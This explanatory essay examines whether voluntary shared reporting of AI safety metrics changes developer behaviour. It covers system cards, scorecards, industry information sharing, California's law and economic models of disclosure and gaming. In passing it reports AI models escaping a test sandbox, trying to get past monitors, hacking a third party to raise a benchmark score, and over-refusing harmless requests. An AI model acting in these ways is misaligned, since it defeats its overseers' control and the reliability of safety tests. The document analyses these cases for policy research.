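# Voluntary shared reporting of AI safety metrics: does it change what developers do?

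## What shared safety reporting is

In shared safety reporting, several AI developers publish information about the safety of their models in a form that lets readers compare developers. This includes safety test scores, descriptions of how each company looks for and handles risks, and accounts of things that went wrong. The main initiatives date from 2023 onwards, when generative AI was spreading quickly and few laws covered it. Supporters expect publication to make developers more careful, while critics doubt that it changes much beyond what companies publish. Most reporting is voluntary, but California law has required the largest developers to do some of it since January 2026.

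The companies at issue are mainly frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The usual American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly usable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Some reporting schemes also cover telecoms operators and start-ups that mostly use other companies' models.

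### From a test to a published number

In a typical safety test, testers give the model a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The safety metric is the share of acceptable answers. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports a "harmless response rate" of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor. Failures therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24% of answers, though Anthropic calls the improvement slight.

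Some metrics are much stricter than an average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. The attackers can read the model's replies and adjust their approach over several turns. When they get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

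Other tests measure what a model can do, and a high score on these is a reason for concern. Testers might check whether a model can find unknown security flaws in software, or whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the scores to judge whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework, and it tightened its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help).

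Developers publish the results mostly in system cards, the reports that come out with a model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, contributed others. The company also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and come out on a separate schedule.

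A card can change after publication. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days later, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. OpenAI also warns that scores from its older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

### Four arrangements

Safety information from different companies comes together in four main ways:

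- A company's own report: OpenAI chose the tests for the GPT-6 Astra card and wrote up the results.
- A common questionnaire: in a scheme backed by the G7 group of large economies, organisations answer the same 39 questions about how they manage risk, and 24 had done so by November 2025, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.
- An outside scorecard: for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit had a panel of experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators, each of them one item scored on evidence about the company.
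- A test run on several companies' models: Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark puts the same prompts to models from different developers.

The arrangements differ in how much the company controls. In its own report, the company chooses the questions and writes the answers. In a questionnaire, someone else chooses the questions, but the company still writes the answers and decides how much to include. In a scorecard, outsiders grade the company and can do so without its agreement. Only a shared test also lets an outsider produce the underlying result.

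They also draw on one another. The Future of Life Institute's panel used system cards, research papers, benchmark results (including HELM Safety) and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Much of its evidence therefore comes from the companies it grades. Agreement between a company's report and its grade is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the grade may be partly based on the report.

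### Results, process and incidents

Besides test results, shared reports can include process descriptions and incident reports. A process description covers what a company does or says it will do, such as how often it reviews risks, who can stop a release, and how an employee can raise a concern. An incident report covers a particular event. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, listed this among several episodes drawn from disclosures by the company and outside researchers.

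Test results and incidents are not always easy to tell apart. Mills's unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken troubling steps, such as trying to get past a monitor. Many of the cases were not yet public. Some came from real use and others from tests the companies had designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs, all of them on tasks it could not solve without escaping. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. So a small percentage in a system card and an alarming count in a news story can both accurately describe the same behaviour.

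Much of what is called shared reporting describes processes and contains few numbers. The G7 questionnaire is mainly about how an organisation identifies, manages and communicates risk. Of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, only four are scores from benchmarks run on the models. The rest cover things such as whistleblowing policy, the quality of a safety framework, or whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities at all. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) grades how much companies disclose about their models, from training data to effects on the economy, so a company that fully disclosed poor safety results could still score well.

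It is still useful to know about a company's process, because a refusal rate cannot show whether anyone there has the authority to act on a bad result. But descriptions of process are hard to rank, and readers can check a score on a public test more easily than a sentence about "regular review".

### Disclosure, practice and outcome

Disclosure is what a company says, practice is what it does, and outcome is how much harm results. People often conflate the three when arguing about reporting, although each can change without the others changing.

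In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs published an estimate of the electricity it had used to train its model, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Wan and colleagues found that it no longer gave such a figure in 2025. This was a drop in disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the company had become more or less wasteful.

A developer can change its safety practices without changing what it reports publicly. For example, its engineers might start keeping an internal log of every risk they notice and fix more problems before release as a result, while the company's public report stays the same. Bogen and colleagues treat internal documentation and public disclosure as separate activities largely for this reason. Internal documentation can help staff spot risks early, while public disclosure usually has less detail and, they think, is unlikely to secure good risk management by itself.

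Outcomes depend on many people besides the developer. If hospitals fix old software, criminals who use AI to break into hospital systems will do less damage, even though no developer has tested or published anything new. Damage can also increase when a criminal group discovers a use for a model that has been on the market for a year.

Two of the three can move in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute found that leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks while weakening earlier promises to pause development near a danger threshold. A weaker promise is not in itself a change in practice, since a company might still pause, but it makes it harder to treat a fuller framework as a sign of more cautious conduct.

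### What "voluntary" covers

In the loosest form of shared reporting, a company publishes a number by choice. OpenAI's blog post *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model. No outside body asked for that figure, and OpenAI could have chosen another. A standing web page is a slightly firmer arrangement, because readers notice when updates stop. OpenAI launched one, the Safety Evaluations Hub, after criticism that it did not take safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

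Companies also make promises to one another and to governments. In a 2025 agreement, included on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, members of that industry body agreed to share information with one another, but they need not make it public. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* contains the text of the pledges that leading developers made to the Biden administration in 2023. Another framework between developers and the US government followed in August 2026, but officials kept its rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

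The most formal promise so far is the White House accord of September 2026, a one-page text that six companies signed. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December they set themselves deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an auditor. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Signing the accord makes a broken promise easier to identify but does not by itself create a penalty.

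Some of what large developers publish is no longer voluntary. The California statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), requires them to post a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislators wrote in the act that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient across developers. Companies still largely choose which tests to run and how to score them, so much of what would make two reports comparable is still voluntary.

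| Date | Initiative | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The G7 launches the Hiroshima AI Process, which later produces the common questionnaire | Bogen and colleagues |
| July 2023 | Leading developers make voluntary pledges to the White House | AGORA |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum | Frontier Model Forum |
| October 2023 | Researchers publish the first Foundation Model Transparency Index; later editions follow in May 2024 and December 2025 | Wan and colleagues |
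| May 2024 | Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2025 | The G7 questionnaire opens | Bogen and colleagues |
| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum members agree to share information with one another | Frontier Model Forum |
| January 2026 | California's reporting law takes effect | DLA Piper |
| July 2026 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the fourth AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute |
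| August 2026 | Developers and the US government agree on a voluntary framework | Nolan |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Basu |
| December 2026 | The six set dates for hiring auditors and for internal controls | Stan |

### The question

The question is whether shared reporting changed what developers did, compared with what they would have done without it. This is difficult to answer because developers test their models for many other reasons. Customers ask for it, a lawsuit or a new law may be on the way, and nobody wants to release a product that embarrasses them.

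In 2026, for example, OpenAI put stricter controls on training and testing after hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to do better on a cybersecurity test. It described the controls in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's practice and disclosure changed within weeks of each other, but it gives the incident as the reason for the new controls. To credit reporting with any part of the change, we would need some evidence that OpenAI would have done less if it had not expected to publish.

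Comparing companies that report with companies that don't has a different problem, because the companies that volunteer may already have been more careful. If so, they would look safer even if reporting had no effect.

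## The case that shared reporting improves safety

Supporters of shared reporting describe four ways a published report could change what companies do. A company might act to protect its reputation. It might copy a method from a rival's report, or its staff might find and fix a problem while writing their own. Lawmakers might also require all companies to do what careful ones already do. Each of these would leave different evidence, so researchers can look for them separately.

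### Reputation

If two companies sell similar models and only one publishes tests showing that its model rarely leaks customers' data, a bank has a reason to choose that one. An engineer who worries about AI risk has a reason to work there, and an investor can expect fewer lawsuits. The other company now risks losing customers, staff and investment if it is careless, a risk it didn't face when nobody could see the difference.

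Anthropic told a group of expert advisers to California's governor that transparency can be cheap, raise consumer trust and push companies into "positive-sum competitions". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point to other readers who could reward or punish a developer. A business that builds a product on the developer's model can look for risks it would inherit, and campaigners can use a poor grade to argue for new laws. The paper also cites research suggesting that companies respond most to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators.

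If shared reporting improves safety, a company with a bad grade should lose something it cares about, such as a contract or a job candidate, and then fix the problem behind the grade. The fix should show up in its tests or staffing as well as in its documents. OpenAI launched a page of safety results after public criticism, which is consistent with companies responding to outside pressure, but this was a change in disclosure rather than in testing or staffing. We would also expect bigger effects at companies that sell to banks and hospitals than at companies whose users mostly pay nothing.

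### Why silence can unravel

Even a company with bad results can have a reason to publish them. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if sellers can prove their quality, buyers should be suspicious of any seller who doesn't. The better firms among those staying silent then have a reason to disclose, which makes buyers more suspicious of the rest, a process economists call unravelling.

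In a hypothetical market, five firms sell models with safety qualities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and buyers will pay one unit more for each point. A firm can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers know the range of qualities but can't tell the silent firms apart, so they assume each one has the average quality of the silent firms.

If all five firms are silent, the average is 30, so the firms at 50 and 40 gain by disclosing. That leaves 10, 20 and 30, with an average of 20, so the firm at 30 discloses too. The last two average 15, so the firm at 20 discloses. Only the firm at 10 stays silent, and it gains nothing by doing so because buyers can infer that it is at 10.

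If disclosure costs 12 units, the firm at 50 still discloses, because it keeps 38, which is more than the average of 30. The firm at 40 would keep only 28, so at first it stays silent. Once the top firm has disclosed, the average among the silent firms falls to 25, and the firm at 40 does better by disclosing too. That lowers the average to 20. The firm at 30 would keep only 18 if it disclosed, so the last three firms stay silent. Buyers value all three at 20, which is too high for the firm at 10 and too low for the firm at 30.

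In general, a firm of quality *q* discloses when *q* − *c* > *m*, where *c* is the cost of disclosure and *m* is the average of the silent firms, counting itself. With these five firms, the outcome depends on the cost as follows:

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that disclose | Quality that buyers credit to a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 10 |
| Between 5 and 10 | 50, 40, 30 | 15 |
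| Between 10 and 15 | 50, 40 | 20 |
| Between 15 and 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Above 20 | None | 30 |

Disclosure also gives firms a reason to improve their quality, which the argument has so far treated as fixed. If the firm at 40 raises its quality to 45 and proves it, buyers pay 5 units more. If a silent firm goes from 20 to 25 in the example with a cost of 12, the average of the three silent firms rises only from 20 to 21.7. The silent firm gets about a third of the reward, and only if buyers find out that the average has risen.

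### How far the conditions hold for AI buyers

The argument needs buyers who can check the claims, understand them and act on them, and it needs disclosure to be cheap.

Buyers can check some claims about AI models. For example, a company can test a customer service model on a few thousand of its own customers' questions. But it can't easily find out whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, or what the developer does when a test goes badly. Published results only partly fill this gap. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is. California's reporting law helps a little with outright lies. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence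 models* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

One of the better arguments for a shared reporting form is that it makes omissions much easier to see. When each company designs its own system card, the card can be very long and still leave out the test a buyer needed. A large company with its own security staff might notice this, but most individual users won't. If a common questionnaire asks about that test, the omission shows up as a blank answer.

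The condition that buyers act on what they read is probably the least likely to hold for catastrophic risks. If a hospital buys a model that leaks patient records, the hospital pays for the leak. If the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and the hospital has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses. In the example, if half the buyers ignore safety, disclosure earns a firm half as much for the same cost. The firm at 50 then gains 10 units by disclosing but pays 12, so no firm discloses.

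Some evidence suggests that business customers influence what developers disclose. The three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. However, the index covers much besides safety, and the pattern doesn't show that customers asked for the information.

The drawbacks of disclosure depend on what a company reveals. Publishing a refusal rate it has already measured costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Publishing the prompts that got past its safeguards could help attackers, and a detailed description of its methods could help rivals. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index, so a company of its size can evidently disclose a great deal, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable models.

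With the conditions partly met, we would expect some companies to disclose a lot and others to stop well short of full disclosure. The index roughly fits this, with scores ranging from 14 to 95. The five Frontier Model Forum members in it all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If the conditions had been fully met, buyers' suspicion of silence would have pushed these companies to disclose more.

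### Learning from rivals

A published method can help a rival even if no customer reads about it. If one developer explains how it tests whether a model can hide its abilities, others can use the test without inventing it themselves. Stelling and colleagues also point out that when one company commits to a measure, the others find it harder to call the measure impractical.

One study suggests that AI developers could improve their safety frameworks a lot by copying each other. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, by promising only what at least one of them had already promised.

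How much companies could learn from each other varies by subject. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, the imaginary company scored 75% against a median of 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated risk officer. On analysing and evaluating risks, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet, in which case companies would have little to learn from each other. The scores also measure written commitments, so a company could raise its score by copying a rival's text without changing its practice.

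If companies learn from each other's reports, a test or safeguard should appear at one developer and then at others, soon after publication and in much the same form. The evidence would be stronger if the later developers named their source. Similar timing alone is weak evidence, because these companies hire from one another and their researchers read the same papers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

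The main industry channel for this kind of learning is the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded it, and Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. xAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. Members must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale and must show a record of safety work, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. An executive from each company sits on the board. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

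Some of its work is public, including eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026 on subjects such as danger thresholds, outside assessments and how widely to share the results of biology tests. It also supports and now manages a fund that has awarded more than $9 million for safety research. One grant paid for a test that developers, regulators and academics can use, with 322 questions on practical problems in virology.

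The rest is confidential. Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum can share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an earlier trial of a simpler version, in which the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security.

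There is good reason to keep this private. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and if it were published, attackers would learn about it before the other companies had fixed their models. A developer will also disclose less if a rival can use the information to win customers or a plaintiff can use it in court. Competitors who exchange information privately can face antitrust problems, so the Forum set up legal protections for the exchange. Confidential sharing has much the same effect as a smaller *c* in the example, because it makes disclosure less damaging to the developer, but this applies only to disclosure to other members.

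The objection is that the public can't check whether the sharing works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their work on making models safer. Three months later the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them or say how many there had been. It could provide evidence without helping attackers, for instance by publishing how many weaknesses members had shared and how long the others took to fix them. Without such evidence, the public can't tell how actively members share information.

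The second of these claims comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May that is mainly about keeping three activities apart:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange between developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it.
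- Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

Suppose a company's testers find a phrase that switches off a model's refusals. Telling other developers about it is information sharing. If a criminal uses the phrase to cause serious harm, the company may have to report the incident to the government, and its engineers' work to block the phrase is incident response.

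The Forum thinks that near misses and other early warnings should generally be reported through voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report would give officials too many minor cases to handle. Companies would also tell their rivals less about weaknesses if doing so created a duty to tell a regulator. This is a reasonable worry, but the Forum is the companies' own industry body, and its proposal would leave much of the early evidence about AI risks with the companies. The public would then learn about many problems only after they had caused harm.

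A standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may become a second industry channel for shared reporting. The companies plan to set it up by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plan is based on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. It is still unclear how the new body would enforce its standards.

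### The work of preparing a report

Preparing a report can change a company before anyone outside reads it. To answer a question about who can stop the release of a dangerous model, someone at the company has to find out. If nobody has that power, the company can leave the answer blank, make an embarrassing admission or give someone the power.

Preparing to report can also stop a company from losing evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, makes a similar argument. By the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered across teams, and some of it may be lost, so the company needs to keep records before anything goes wrong. A developer that expects to report incidents has a reason to start those records early, and its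 engineers can also use them to catch smaller problems.

Some evidence suggests that outside requests have this effect. For the 2024 edition of their transparency index, Wan and colleagues asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and companies set up internal processes to produce them. Because these processes were about transparency, they show a change in how companies collect information, but not necessarily in how they handle risk. Interviews with companies that answered the G7 questionnaire provide more direct evidence about risk handling.

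Stelling and colleagues reached a related view by studying only the documents. They found safety frameworks too vague for outsiders to hold companies to them, with phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions. But they thought the frameworks might still be useful inside a company, as drafts of a risk management system that staff improve over time. If they are right, a framework that deserves its low score could still have helped its company manage risk.

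If this mechanism works, companies would make internal changes while preparing a report, such as starting a risk log, repeating a test or delaying a release. The effect should be largest for a company's first report, since staff can reuse much of the text in later years. It should be small at a company where the communications team writes the report without involving the engineers. Outsiders rarely see these internal changes. They mostly depend on what staff tell them, and people who have spent months on a report have some reason to say it was worthwhile.

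### From voluntary practice to law

Voluntary reporting could also matter because lawmakers copy it. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and twelve companies published their own after the Seoul summit of 2024. In September 2025, California's legislators passed a reporting law that requires every large frontier developer to publish such a framework. They wrote in the law that the major developers had already made this "an industry best practice".

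The law also builds on voluntary practice. A company can meet its duty to publish a report on each new model by putting the information in a system card, a format developers already used. A large developer must also explain how it builds "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, a provision that the Governor of California (2025) highlighted when he signed the bill. Future voluntary standards can therefore influence what companies do under the law without new legislation.

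In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the bill's author said it would write companies' voluntary commitments into law so that all of them would compete on equal terms. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law, on the grounds that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did.

Companies that sign the EU code commit to keeping a "state-of-the-art" safety framework up to date, so when the best companies improve their methods, the others may have to follow. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a draft of the code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Such passages are weak evidence, and they did not treat them as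 proof that a company would comply, but the passages do show that the drafters were mostly asking for things that several developers had already discussed in public.

Supporters think this matters for safety because competition can weaken voluntary promises. Anthropic warned that without the California law, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure work. When the law was about to take effect, Anthropic wrote that companies could no longer quietly abandon these commitments. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document, which can go further than the law and might inform future laws.

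California's law has in turn inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). The paper also gives another reason to start with disclosure. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait too long may leave people unprotected, and developers' reports give them evidence for better rules later. Even some critics of the California approach want to build on voluntary practice. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that federal agencies should be able to set binding standards, which could draw on practices that emerge from industry commitments.

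If voluntary reporting serves as a template for legislation, we should see lawmakers borrow its formats and say so, and then see reluctant companies do what only willing ones did before. California lawmakers clearly did the first, so the evidence for this mechanism is better than for the other three. It is less clear what would have happened without the voluntary frameworks. Wiener's earlier and more prescriptive bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The frameworks may then have given lawmakers the basis for a bill he would sign, but they may also have made it easier to settle for a law that mainly requires companies to describe their own precautions.

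## The case against relying on voluntary reporting

Some critics think voluntary reporting is too weak to change much, because companies choose what to publish, outsiders rarely check it, and a company can stop reporting when its rivals don't report. Others think it can do harm by drawing effort towards the reported metrics, making models look safer than they are, and weakening support for new laws.

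The complaint that voluntary reports are ignored partly conflicts with the complaint that they do harm, because a report that everyone ignores can't distort a company's priorities or reassure a lawmaker. Both could still be right about different readers. A safety framework might have no effect on a company's engineers and still persuade a senator that the industry is managing the problem.

### Why it may be too weak

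Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests on a new model that is no safer overall than the old one. By chance, the new model will probably do slightly better on about ten tests and slightly worse on the rest. If the company publishes only the better results, its report will be misleading even though every number in it is true. The unravelling argument, in which buyers become suspicious of silence, doesn't apply here because buyers don't know that the other tests exist.

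Outsiders could catch some of this by repeating the tests, but they often lack the details they need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. For 180 pairs, both the developer and an outsider had tested the model. The outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer, and the developers gave none.

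When several organisations score the same model, they often get different results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had used the same measure on the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Their collection is incomplete, but in it developers were the only source in just 0.8% of cases on public safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. The bigger problem is probably the private tests that developers write themselves, which outsiders can't repeat.

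Critics argue that competition will lead companies to abandon voluntary reporting when it hurts their business. A developer might find, a month before launch, that its new model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. If it publishes the result, it may have to delay the launch while its engineers improve the safeguards, and a rival that tests less could take its customers. Because reporting is voluntary, the developer could instead change its policy and launch on time. Critics therefore expect companies to drop their promises when the public most needs them. The Future of Life Institute found that leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development, which fits this worry.

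Supporters can accept most of this and still prefer weak reports to none. A developer that publishes nothing can neglect its tests without anyone noticing. Outsiders could tell that companies had weakened their promises only because the companies had published the earlier versions. Reuel and colleagues could count the missing settings only because developers had published the scores. This is a good reason to keep voluntary reporting, but it doesn't answer critics who object to using it in place of audits or laws.

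### Effort moves to what is measured

Paul Milgrom, one of the economists behind the unravelling argument, also helped show how measurement can backfire. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies people who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

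Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best contract sometimes has no bonus. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. Suppose the job is worthless without some care. Suppose also that the builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care. The builder will then follow the homeowner's wishes and do some of each. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder earns more by spending an hour on speed than on care, so all the hours go into speed and the job is worth nothing.

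This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is:

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. *C*₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured work becomes when the worker does more measured work, and *C*₂₂ is how much harder it becomes when the worker does more unmeasured work. The bonus should be less than *B*₁ if the tasks compete (*C*₁₂ is positive) and more than *B*₁ if doing one makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ is negative).

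For an AI developer, good publicity acts as the bonus. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some work on a published test, and the others look for dangers that no test covers yet. The test score starts at 50 and rises by 5 points for each engineer working on the test. Protecting the public takes both kinds of work, so in this example the level of protection is the number of engineers in one group multiplied by the number in the other.

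| Engineers on the published test | Engineers on unmeasured dangers | Published score | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 90 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A reader who sees only the score would think the company was becoming safer. But publicity might also persuade the company to hire more people. With two more engineers, it could assign eight to the test and four to unmeasured dangers. The score would be 90 and protection would be 32, up from 25 at the start. So the harm depends on whether reporting adds to a company's total safety effort or only redirects existing effort.

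It also depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. Engineers may discover new dangers while building a jailbreak test, in which case rewarding the test helps with both. If the two compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. A developer could assign the published tests to one team and the search for new dangers to another, which it would judge in some other way.

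A measure can also become less accurate when people try to raise their scores on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave students answers to questions on statewide tests to get a better performance rating. Those students' scores were no longer a good guide to what they knew. A model's test scores are likewise a poor guide to its abilities when its training data includes the test questions.

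Some safety scores are easy to raise without making a model safer. In a test called R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, known as F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what would happen if a model always answered "unsafe". In the current version of the test, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so 52.7% of the model's verdicts would be correct and it would catch every unsafe record. Its score would be:

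F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower than a model that always answers "unsafe" would, even though all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A developer that trained a model to raise its F1 score could therefore end up with one that labels every record unsafe. Wang and colleagues don't report that any developer has done this. They point to an easy fix, which is to average the model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, so that always answering "unsafe" earns only 0.5.

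Refusal rates have a similar problem. A developer can raise its model's refusal rate by making it refuse harmless requests too, so researchers created tests of over-refusal. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal. If a company has to publish both numbers, readers can see whether its model refuses too much.

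One reply to Goodhart's law is that publishing scores helps people discover bad measures, which they can then revise. This works only if someone keeps revising the measures, and a developer that scores well on the old test has little reason to replace it.

### When good scores are taken for safety

A high score can mislead people even if nobody tried to game the test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured something distinct or mostly how capable a model was. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

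The main analysis used 26 chat models. It first combined their results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

They then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

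| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
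| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

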